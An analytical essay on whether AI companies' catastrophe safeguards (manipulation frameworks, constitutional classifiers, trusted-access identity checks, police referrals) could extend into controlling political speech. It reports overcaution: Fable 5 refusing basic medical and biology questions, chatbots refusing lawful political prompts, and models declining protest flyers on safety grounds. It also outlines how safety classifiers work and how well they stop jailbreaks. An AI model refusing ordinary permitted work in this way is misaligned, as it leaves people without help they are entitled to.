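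In July 2025 the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) set out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties apply either way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the code must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs, on a large scale or among important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It sets no threshold, such as a number of deaths or changed votes, and leaves companies to define what level of risk is acceptable.

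OpenAI therefore needed a document that covered manipulation. On 28 May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the European code and California's SB 53. The framework's manipulation category includes "influence operations, election interference, or other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion". The framework also uses California's threshold for a catastrophe as an example of severe harm, although California's law does not concern public opinion.

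This is a modest but well-documented case of safeguards widening. OpenAI had taken persuasion off its list of severe risks, but a European rule led it to put persuasion on another list, alongside weapons. The practical effect has been small so far. OpenAI sets danger levels for weapons and cyberattacks but not for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and thinks monitoring for misuse after release may work better than testing beforehand.

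Google has gone further by adding harmful manipulation to its own safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). This was about ten weeks after the European code appeared, though the timing may be a coincidence. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would probably cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google does not say which contexts count or how much change is substantial. It labels the threshold exploratory, and reasons that manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other threats and that society can defend itself.

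If a model crossed the threshold, Google would choose from the same measures it lists for weapons and cyberattacks, which include training the model to refuse, monitoring, acting against accounts and verifying users. Google could apply these safeguards to political argument without a new policy, because its framework already provides for this. Google DeepMind (2026) has since tested manipulation on volunteers, measuring how well it works and how readily a model attempts it.

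### Would a persuasive model be a catastrophe?

The case for treating persuasion as a security risk depends on scale. The canvassers in the 2026 experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a model could hold that many in an evening. A government that controlled the leading models could campaign in every home at once, while its opponents still had to recruit volunteers. If it used that advantage to stay in power or to build support for a war, it could do more damage than most cyberattacks.

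Some manipulation could also lead directly to disasters that everyone already considers catastrophic, such as when a model talks a laboratory technician into handing over a pathogen or an engineer into disabling a power station. But a rule against helping with weapons and attacks can cover those cases, whatever the model says to its victim. A separate category for persuasion is needed only for harms that occur because people vote, protest or refuse a vaccine, and those are the cases where a safeguard is most likely to restrict political speech.

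The experiments offer limited support for treating those harms as comparable to those of biological weapons. A remaining shift of 1.9 points on a scale of agreement does not mean that 1.9% of voters changed sides, and a rival campaign could use AI to argue back. On present evidence, AI is a very effective and inexpensive campaign tool. Its influence could be greater on people who spend years talking to a chatbot they trust, and experiments with a single short conversation cannot rule that out.

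Only some tests for dangerous persuasion require judging political speech, although opponents sometimes argue that all of them do. The British researchers assigned models positions from left and right and measured how far they shifted people's views, without having to decide which position was correct. CAISI's scoring of Chinese government narratives, by contrast, required somebody to decide which narratives were misleading.

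The political judgement comes later, when a company or an official decides which persuasive conversations to stop. A model may use the same methods to talk a million parents out of a measles vaccine as to talk them into it. If "harmful" refers to the results, someone has to rule that one campaign is harmful and the other is not. This is easy for measles, but it would be much harder for a campaign opposing a war or supporting a nuclear power station.

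One experiment suggests a limit that applies regardless of viewpoint. Forcing the AI to write short, slow messages made it about 4 points less persuasive, whatever it was arguing. But someone would still need to identify which conversations were political, and people would get less from those conversations. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for how much they had learned.

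American courts would probably reject a government cap on how many facts a chatbot may give a voter. Such a cap looks quite similar to the limits on campaign spending that the Supreme Court struck down in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) because they reduced the quantity of political speech. The Court called the idea of restricting some speakers to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

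### Lies, false identities and hidden sponsors

A narrower rule could target deception. If it covered false claims, someone would again have to decide what is true, and the rule would miss most of the persuasive effect, since accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones. The Supreme Court has also been wary of a general power to punish lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals.

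But audiences need some help with accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between the share of a partner's claims that were false and whether participants thought that partner had lied. They conclude that accuracy will depend heavily on the people who build and run the models. A company can train a model to check its facts on every subject, for every side, without an official list of political falsehoods.

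A rule against false identity avoids more of the difficulty. Suppose one office abroad uses a chatbot to run 500 accounts while posing as British pensioners. Investigators can establish that from payments, login records and shared instructions, and the answer is the same whichever party the accounts support. A California law in force since 2019 follows this principle and forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to influence a vote or a sale.

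Such a rule has to apply only to coordinated accounts that also use false identities. Volunteers who read from a party's script are coordinating too, and the Supreme Court protected anonymous leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Officials could also enforce a neutral rule selectively by investigating only the networks that oppose them. But they would at least have to prove who ran the accounts, which a court can check more easily than whether an argument was manipulative.

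The rule would still allow much persuasion. A campaign could openly offer voters a chatbot with a party logo, and the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite has not found that labelling messages as AI-made makes them less persuasive. People who think superhuman persuasion is dangerous in itself will find the rule inadequate. Those who regard open argument as protected speech, however persuasive it is, will see allowing the labelled chatbot as the rule's purpose.

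AI companies can deceive users too. The same paper warns that the firms controlling the best models could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions those models will argue for. A safeguard against persuasion could have this effect if it made a model refuse to write for one side of a referendum while helping the other. Outsiders can test for this slant with the prompt pairs that OMB suggests to federal buyers, and companies could publish the results.

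None of the current definitions is limited to concealed influence. The European code emphasizes influence that people cannot detect, but it also covers persuasion in general. OpenAI's phrase "coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion" could describe a hostile intelligence service or, to an unsympathetic reader, a trade union's advertising before an election. Limiting both texts to campaigns that hide who is speaking would still cover an intelligence service posing as pensioners, but not the union's advertising.

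## What AI companies' safeguards block, from weapons to politics

Companies enforce frameworks like OpenAI's and Google's with software that scans conversations and staff who close accounts. Anthropic has described its software in unusual detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how the company builds a filter that blocks help with weapons, and very little of the method is specific to weapons.

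### From written rules to a working filter

The engineers start with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that sorts subjects into permitted and forbidden. For chemical weapons, the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while the forbidden side includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production.

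A filter needs many thousands of examples to learn from, so a language model writes them. Engineers use a version of the model that they have not trained to refuse, and prompt it to write questions in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers. They translate and paraphrase these examples to produce more. They also add many ordinary conversations so that the filter learns what innocent requests look like.

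They use these examples to train two classifiers, which are also language models. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer while the main model is still writing it, and after each word or part of a word it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more weapons requests but also blocks more innocent ones.

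The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which made it far too strict to sell. The team then lengthened the permitted list and reset the thresholds, which cut refusals to about 1.74% for rules covering biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A version with rules on chemical weapons alone added about 19 refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. This version stopped 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without it, and increased the computing needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

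Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a two-stage successor that needs less computing power. The first stage screens every conversation by reading internal calculations that the main model performs anyway. It passes suspicious conversations to a second stage, which looks at the question and answer together. This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one conversation in 2,000, and used about a fortieth as much computing power as an earlier single-stage design by the same team. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system added roughly 1% to the computing power required and reduced refusals of harmless requests by 87%.

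A low average rate of wrongly blocked conversations can hide a much higher rate for a few users. If one conversation in a hundred concerned biology, a filter that wrongly blocked 5% of those and nothing else would have an overall rate of only 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter made more mistakes on chemistry questions than on others.

### The same method with other rules

Sharma and colleagues list flexibility among the method's advantages. To address a new danger, engineers rewrite the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. The team did this once in the paper, when it switched to the chemical weapons rules, and suggests that the method could also cover models that act against their developers' intentions.

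The company Astroware AI has since applied the method to a much longer list of subjects. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories that range from pathogens to hate and disinformation. Anyone can download the filter, and the smaller of its two versions is tiny by current standards. For every forbidden subcategory, the developers generated a harmless request that used the same vocabulary for a different purpose, to teach the filter to judge intent and not just react to alarming words.

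On public benchmarks, the smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The 4.3% figure cannot be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, because benchmarks contain many more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic.

The chemists behind a weapons filter can't rule on political truth, but HaloGuard makes that less reassuring, because a developer can now write "health disinformation" into a constitution and have a language model generate the training examples. The resulting filter would censor crudely, since its standard of truth would come from the model that wrote the examples and would not cover claims that appeared a month later. A government or company willing to accept crude results could still build one quickly.

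The fall in cost matters for the same reason as in Volokh's street-camera example. When screening added almost a quarter to the computing bill, a company had a financial reason to reserve it for the worst dangers, but now that it adds only 1%, that reason has mostly gone.

### What Fable 5's filters covered

Anthropic has already used its safeguards for more than preventing catastrophes. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which is training another model on Fable's answers. Distillation can help a rival copy an expensive product, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in stopping it. If a classifier was triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

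Another safeguard limited Fable's help with developing frontier AI models, at first without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within two days of the launch, the company had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. In its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, and that it could release a hidden one sooner and target it more narrowly.

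Control did expand here beyond weapons, to protecting Anthropic's own technology and to AI research, but it came no closer to politics. The secrecy is more worrying than the choice of subject. If a company secretly weakened its model's answers on immigration, most users would assume the model was not very good on that subject.

The biology filter affected many more people. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, collected complaints about it. One user asked whether mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell, and the writer Ben Thompson asked about a study linking weight-loss drugs to a lower risk of breast cancer. The filter switched both to the older model. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, called this "very Orwellian" and predicted that companies would profile their users and censor answers accordingly. The group's director compared it with the moderation of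 COVID-19 posts.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) reports how often the model refused to answer questions from eight medical question sets. Fable 5 refused 17% of the questions in a set modelled on the American medical licensing exam, 20% in a set about published research, and 99% in a set on diagnosing rare diseases. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost none of the text questions.

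The model's refusals did not match any sensible measure of danger. In the licensing set, 92% of refusals were for questions about basic science, such as how a drug acts on a receptor. In the rare disease set, the model refused nearly every case of inherited metabolic disorder in children but answered many cases of autoimmune disease in adults. It answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and refused a third.

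Okonkwo and colleagues sent their questions through Anthropic's interface for programmers, so they got no answer from the older model when Fable refused. On the chat site, the older model would normally have answered, so most users got a lower-quality answer rather than none. In another test, Fable scored 93% on graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 handled the ones it refused, and 56% when each refusal counted as a failure, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

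Sacks was right that the filter was blocking a lot of lawful speech, though a political pattern is harder to see. A filter is bad if it stops a paediatrician from asking about phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder, but such mistakes don't favour any political party.

### The cyber filters after Fable's return

When the government lifted its export order at the end of June, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had always set these filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so if the filter makes a small error, the request it lets through is more often innocent than dangerous. Anthropic had made the margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

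In more than 99% of cases, the new classifier stops the technique that had alarmed officials. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Yet Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws that the technique had made Fable reveal. Programmers therefore face extra refusals meant to stop Fable from doing what other models can already do. A lawyer writing for the firm Steptoe had seen Fable balk at bland questions about pharmaceutical patents, and found it "even touchier than before" after its return.

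SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* makes the best case for worrying that these safeguards will grow into control of speech. SpeechMap is a volunteer project that asks models to write contentious things and records which ones comply. The essay notes that Anthropic chose Fable's filters itself at launch, but that by July the Commerce Department had reviewed and approved them in private talks. Outsiders can't tell whether officials also had demands about biology, because the existing filter may have already satisfied them. The essay argues that officials could use the same process for any other topic they come to regard as an emergency.

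SpeechMap also ran its usual prompts on the restored model. Only a small fraction of the results changed, so the model was about as willing to write political speech as before, even though a government had just pressed for a tighter security filter. The essay warns against taking comfort from this, since its complaint is about who now controls the filter. That is reasonable, but the essay goes too far when it says Anthropic can't meaningfully loosen the cyber filters, because the company has publicly promised to reduce their false alarms.

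### Political refusals since 2024

The longest comparison comes from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) examined six chatbots in February 2024, before companies had put classifiers like Anthropic's into their products. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. The chatbots would also often argue one side of a question but not the other.

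Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) repeated the exercise in August and September 2025 with eight newer models and 64 prompts for each. The lawful but controversial prompts asked for arguments or Facebook posts on subjects such as reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. The researchers counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal. They had also tested models from three of the companies in 2024, and all three companies' models had become more willing to answer.

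| Company | Arguments accepted, 2024 and 2025 | Facebook posts accepted, 2024 and 2025 | All prompts, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100%, 100% | 0%, 58% | 36%, 73% |
| Google | 70%, 100% | 33%, 85% | 46%, 91% |
| OpenAI | 100%, 100% | 56%, 68% | 71%, 80% |

xAI's Grok 4 accepted everything, and the models from Meta and the French company Mistral accepted 95%. These are small samples. The researchers sent each prompt once, in English, and had added prompts since 2024, so part of the change may come from the questions. But a rise from 36% to 73% is too large to explain that way with much confidence.

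Political refusals fell while companies were building their strongest weapons filters. GPT-5, which OpenAI released with special safeguards against biological weapons, accepted more political prompts than its predecessor. By August 2025 xAI was filtering requests about biological and chemical weapons, but Grok 4 still refused none of the 64 prompts. Anthropic's figure is weaker evidence because the audit tested Claude Sonnet 4, which lacked the strict weapons protections of Claude Opus 4.

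The companies' written rules improved much less. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that seven of the eight companies restricted disinformation, but none fully explained what harm they meant to prevent. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba did not define the term. Anthropic's definition, the most detailed, included false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues. A company with such a rule could start refusing many more requests without changing its written policy.

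SpeechMap's results are less encouraging. In spring 2025, it found that OpenAI's newer models were less willing than its older ones to answer political prompts, according to All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test*. By 2026, SpeechMap had collected 569,000 responses from 269 models. It gave Anthropic a score of 39.3 out of 100, near the bottom of its ranking of companies, while the best models from Mistral and xAI completed about 98% of requests.

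The results for Anthropic's individual models do not fit well with the idea that its low score comes from concern about weapons making the company more cautious about speech. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 51% of SpeechMap's requests, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, completed only 21%. Anthropic released Haiku under a looser weapons standard, so a stricter weapons filter did not cause its lower completion rate.

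SpeechMap's scores also depend on which language model judges whether each answer complied. When the project replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with a cheaper Grok model, Anthropic's score fell from 42.9 to 39.3, although its models had not changed. Grok's developer, xAI, is one of the companies in the ranking, but few other scores moved much, so there is no strong sign of favouritism. Still, a difference of three or four points between companies means little.

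A company can easily change these results without retraining its model. A version of Grok completed only 78% of the requests, well below xAI's usual level. After SpeechMap published the figure, xAI rewrote the model's standing instructions, and on a second test the model completed between 94% and 98%, depending on its mode. A company under pressure to make a model more restrictive could presumably do so just as fast.

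### The companies' own tests

Companies have begun to publish their own political tests, and the results look much better than SpeechMap's. Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to under 2% in Llama 4. In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics and counted political refusals as one of five kinds of bias. It reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models.

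Anthropic followed in November with a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request from opposite political sides. The test rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94% of pairs, and the model refused 3% of requests. Google's and xAI's models scored slightly higher than Claude on even-handedness, and OpenAI's and Meta's scored lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the main grader, so it graded its own answers. Anthropic checked a sample of the grades with other models, including GPT-5, and published the prompts and method so others could repeat the test.

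The gap between a refusal rate of 3% and a SpeechMap score of 39 comes largely from what the testers asked for. Anthropic mostly used requests that a student or policy analyst might make, while SpeechMap deliberately includes speech that many people would find offensive and marks evasive answers as failures. The refusal rate is more useful for someone who wants help with an essay on tax policy, and the SpeechMap score for someone who wants to know whether a model will write what its maker dislikes.

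In July 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a pattern that neither kind of test would have caught. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, it asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries that allow such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where the laws of restrictive countries such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia do not apply. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek contributed heavily to the gap, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyers.

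Some of the refusals were worded as safety concerns. Claude Opus 4 declined a request for a protest flyer partly on the grounds that it might put people at risk. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. The Board could not determine the cause, and it warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. Models trained to avoid danger may have learned to treat dissent as dangerous, because training a model to refuse one kind of request can make it refuse others. Or the training data may simply contain less criticism of governments that punish it. The Board wants companies to publish government requests that affect a model's answers, which would at least show which refusals officials had asked for.

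### Banning hackers and propagandists

The same companies also close accounts, and in this work the same staff handle weapons, hacking and politics. OpenAI's first public report on such cases, in February 2024, covered five government-linked hacking groups. In May it described five covert influence campaigns run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. By October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks, including hackers, scammers and propagandists.

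An Anthropic report from spring 2025 covers the same mixture of cases. In one, a beginner used Claude to write malicious software. In another, a business that sold political influence used Claude to decide when more than a hundred fake social media accounts should like, share or comment on posts. In both cases, investigators searched records of customers' requests to Claude.

The political work reuses staff and tools from the security work but did not grow out of it. Social media companies had been removing networks of fake accounts for years, and OpenAI hired Ben Nimmo, who had led such investigations at Meta, in the same month as its first report. The investigators mostly rely on evidence of deception, such as one operator using many identities.

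AI companies' safeguards sometimes reach domestic politics. In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts it linked to a marketing company in the Philippines that had produced large numbers of comments praising the country's president. OpenAI objected to hiding who was behind the comments, not to the praise. But the public learns only of the cases a company chooses to publish, and cannot check whether it pursues every party's fake supporters equally.

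The agreement that brought Fable 5 back is another reason for caution, because in it Anthropic promised to give its government partners its threat reports before publication. Nothing in the promise limits it to reports about hacking. If a future report described a fake campaign against the president's party, officials would read about it before voters did. CISA sent information to companies, whereas here the government would receive it, but both arrangements create a regular channel between security officials and companies that handle political speech.

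### Objections from people who fear catastrophes

Some people who work on preventing AI catastrophes think companies should stop calling the refusal of offensive content "safety". They were already arguing this when companies presented image generators' refusal to draw realistic faces as a way of reducing risk. They suspect that many such restrictions mainly protect companies from lawsuits and embarrassment. People who keep hearing "safety" used this way may stop listening when somebody uses the word about a pandemic. A filter can also hide a fault in the model that developers ought to fix. The critics want companies to admit when liability is the reason for a restriction, and to use different names for preventing offence and preventing mass death.

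Others in the same community reply that the quarrel between people who fear catastrophes and people who fear bias is much older than these filters, and that few people form their views from having a request for a picture refused. They add that a chatbot that threatens its users with violence would also damage the field's reputation. Lutnick's attack on "censorship" in the name of national security suggests that the critics had a point about reputation. But better labels would not have satisfied Sacks, who complained about a filter that did target weapons but blocked too much.

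Free-speech advocates have proposed much the same division to the safety community. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt wrote that child exploitation and even existential risks "need to be firmly tackled", but objected to the assumption that AI should never produce anything called disinformation or hate speech. Their 2025 audit deliberately left out prompts that could pose existential risks.

Extremist propaganda is harder to place on either side of that division. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for acts such as joining extremist movements and sexually abusing children. FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, counts refusal as progress. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had almost stopped complying, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly everything. In the free-speech audit of 2025, an earlier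 Gemini had accepted more political prompts than either GPT-5 or Claude. The studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that companies still find it difficult to make models refuse to recruit for terrorism without also refusing some ordinary political argument.

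## Identity checks and reports to the police

A classifier can examine a request but has very little information about the person who typed it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair a system or a thief who wants to break into it. The same problem arises in biology, where Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

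A company can refuse such requests from everybody, answer them for everybody, or find out who is asking. Anthropic began by blocking almost all biology on Fable 5. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which cut biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic wants to open those subjects to professionals through trusted access, under which people who prove something about themselves get fewer refusals. Weapons safeguards therefore create demand for identity checks, much of it from legitimate users whom the filters keep refusing.

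### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its models through its programming interface in April 2025, saying that it wanted to prevent unsafe use. Developers had to pass the check to use two features that have little to do with weapons: a new image generator and summaries of the o3 model's reasoning, which could help a rival copy the model.

Under OpenAI's current rules, described in *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to give its legal name, address and registration or tax number. A person who has to prove their identity must photograph an original government ID and sometimes take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI also runs the business check on advertisers. Applicants who fail keep their existing access, but OpenAI won't give details of the decision, and its staff can't override it.

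OpenAI started its trusted access programme for security work in February 2026. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products that gained two access tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Anthropic divided its own scheme into three tiers in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the requirements, which are much stricter for access to more powerful capabilities.

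| Tier | Who can apply | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals aged 18 or over, organisations, governments | For individuals, a government ID, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations only | Details of the organisation, its security work and its plans for the model |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | A government ID and possibly a selfie; organisations add their registration details |
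| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Confirmation of background checks, and evidence of professional testing work |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test systems such as power grids, and a review in which the US government takes part |

The security key protects against someone stealing a verified account and using its privileges. Verified users still get some refusals, because OpenAI keeps some safeguards even for Red access. OpenAI also removed Blue access from some approved individuals after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would be approved.

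Access is harder to get for biology than for security research. A freelance security researcher can apply for Blue access with a passport, but OpenAI's biology tier accepts only organisations, so a retired virologist writing a book cannot apply. Organisations must prove their identity, the applicant's affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also requires them to report suspected misuse to the company within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* does not give even vetted institutions help with weaponisation. Anthropic built its programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August.

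Anthropic's contractor, Persona, collects and holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that company staff can look at the records, for instance to review an appeal, but do not copy the images. Anthropic promises not to train models on them and to share them only with its fraud-prevention partners or where the law requires it. Anthropic also decides how long Persona keeps them, but its help page does not state the period.

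Anthropic requires everyone in its cyber programme, except some exempt organisations, to let it retain their conversations so that it can watch for misuse. OpenAI warned in April that customers who want it to keep no data might face limits on its most permissive models. One company therefore holds a verified Claude user's name while another holds their questions about breaking into computers, and a court order could bring the two together.

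Besides identity, Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an applicant works, the risk that somebody could compel access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, according to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). These criteria are sensible because they bear on where a hacking tool might end up. But the security team of a newspaper in an authoritarian country could fail the first two through no fault of its own.

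Anthropic's list of activities forbidden in every tier includes "election interference", which sounds political. The other items are things like extortion and the mass destruction of data, so the phrase probably refers to hacking election systems, but a definition would remove the doubt.

### The rule for cloud companies

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that other industries already have to collect such "know your customer" information and that the proposal would also have let officials restrict malicious users' access to American servers.

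The identity checks were first meant to fight ordinary cybercrime. In January 2021 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identification rules because foreign hackers were renting American servers to hide their attacks. Biden's AI order later extended the policy to catastrophic risk by adding reports on foreigners who train powerful models, and the department put both requirements into a single proposal.

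The Commerce Department had still not finalised the rule in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order but not his own. In May the department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule on exports of AI chips and model weights, and a writer in the National Law Review concluded that no American export control would then restrict cloud computing services.

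Lawyers at Miller & Chevalier were more worried by the same month's announcements, pointing to new "catch-all" controls that could apply to cloud companies because of a customer's identity or activities. The department also recommended checking a customer's address and date of incorporation and asking for a certificate of intended use. A cloud company that might be liable for a customer's conduct has good reason to do these checks even without a final rule. Neither the controls nor the checks apply to people who only chat with a model.

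### Age checks for chatbots

Two Senate bills from 2025 would make companies check far more people than any weapons programme does. In September Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act. Companies that offer companion chatbots would have to make every user open an account and verify their age, and would need a parent's consent before giving a minor access. In October Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it also required age checks for most general-purpose chatbots. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners passed an age check, and asking for a date of birth would not be enough.

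The sponsors were responding to sexual conversations between chatbots and children and to suicides like that of the fourteen-year-old whose mother sued Character.AI. Neither bill concerns weapons. Online age checks also predate the worry about chatbots. Louisiana has required them for pornography sites since January 2023, many states have copied its law, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas version in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. That ruling concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors, so it is unclear whether it supports checking everyone who wants help with an essay.

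The GUARD Act shares some sponsors with catastrophic-risk legislation. A month before it was introduced, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through Energy Department testing before release. But the two bills are separate, and the age checks would work the same way without the testing bill.

Persona, which verifies the identities of some Claude users, also checks ages for ChatGPT and estimates them from faces for the game platform Roblox, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026, and an adult whom the system takes for a teenager can prove otherwise with a selfie. A single check could easily come to serve both child protection and weapons policy, but child protection had created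 a market for such checks on its own.

Age checks also affect more people, because a company can't identify the minors among its users without assessing the adults too. It can limit identity checks for attack code to the few customers who want it.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an eighteen-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the town's secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its monitoring picked up conversations about gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police. The company decided against it because its policy was to report only a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and it did not think the messages showed one.

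Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. The company then promised to loosen its standard for referrals, so that staff could report a user who had not named a target, method or time, and to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. It also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban, and promised to get better at recognising banned users who return. Identity checks are an obvious way to do that, so the case also became an argument for them.

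The pressure came from a shooting that killed eight people. It was not a catastrophe under California's law, which requires more than 50 casualties and one of several listed causes. OpenAI had already said in August 2025 that it might report users who threatened other people, in a statement mainly about users in mental distress. But it relied on automated monitoring, human reviewers and account bans, which AI companies also use against hackers. Without monitoring for dangerous users, a company would have had nothing to report.

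US federal law requires online services to report child abuse images they find but does not make them search for any. It allows, but does not require, them to tell the police about an emergency that threatens someone's life. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, though it is unsettled which chatbots count as hosting services. If Congress ordered companies to scan conversations for threats, courts might treat the scanning as a government search, which normally needs a warrant.

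Because few users plan attacks, even an accurate monitor can also flag far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A monitor that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent users. Human reviewers can clear most of the innocent users, such as novelists and angry teenagers, but a looser standard for referral will send the police to more of them, while a stricter one means the company will sometimes dismiss a real attacker, as OpenAI did.

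### Do people ask less when someone knows who they are?

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The justices thought people would hesitate to put their names to such a request. Critics of identity checks make the same argument about chatbots. A user who has shown a passport may decide not to ask how a nerve agent works, even for a school essay, and records of refused requests won't include a question that was never asked.

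In the best-known measurement, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and al-Qaeda before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the NSA. Visits fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the method. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Both studies concern lawful reading, and Penney's subjects are close to those that weapons filters screen for.

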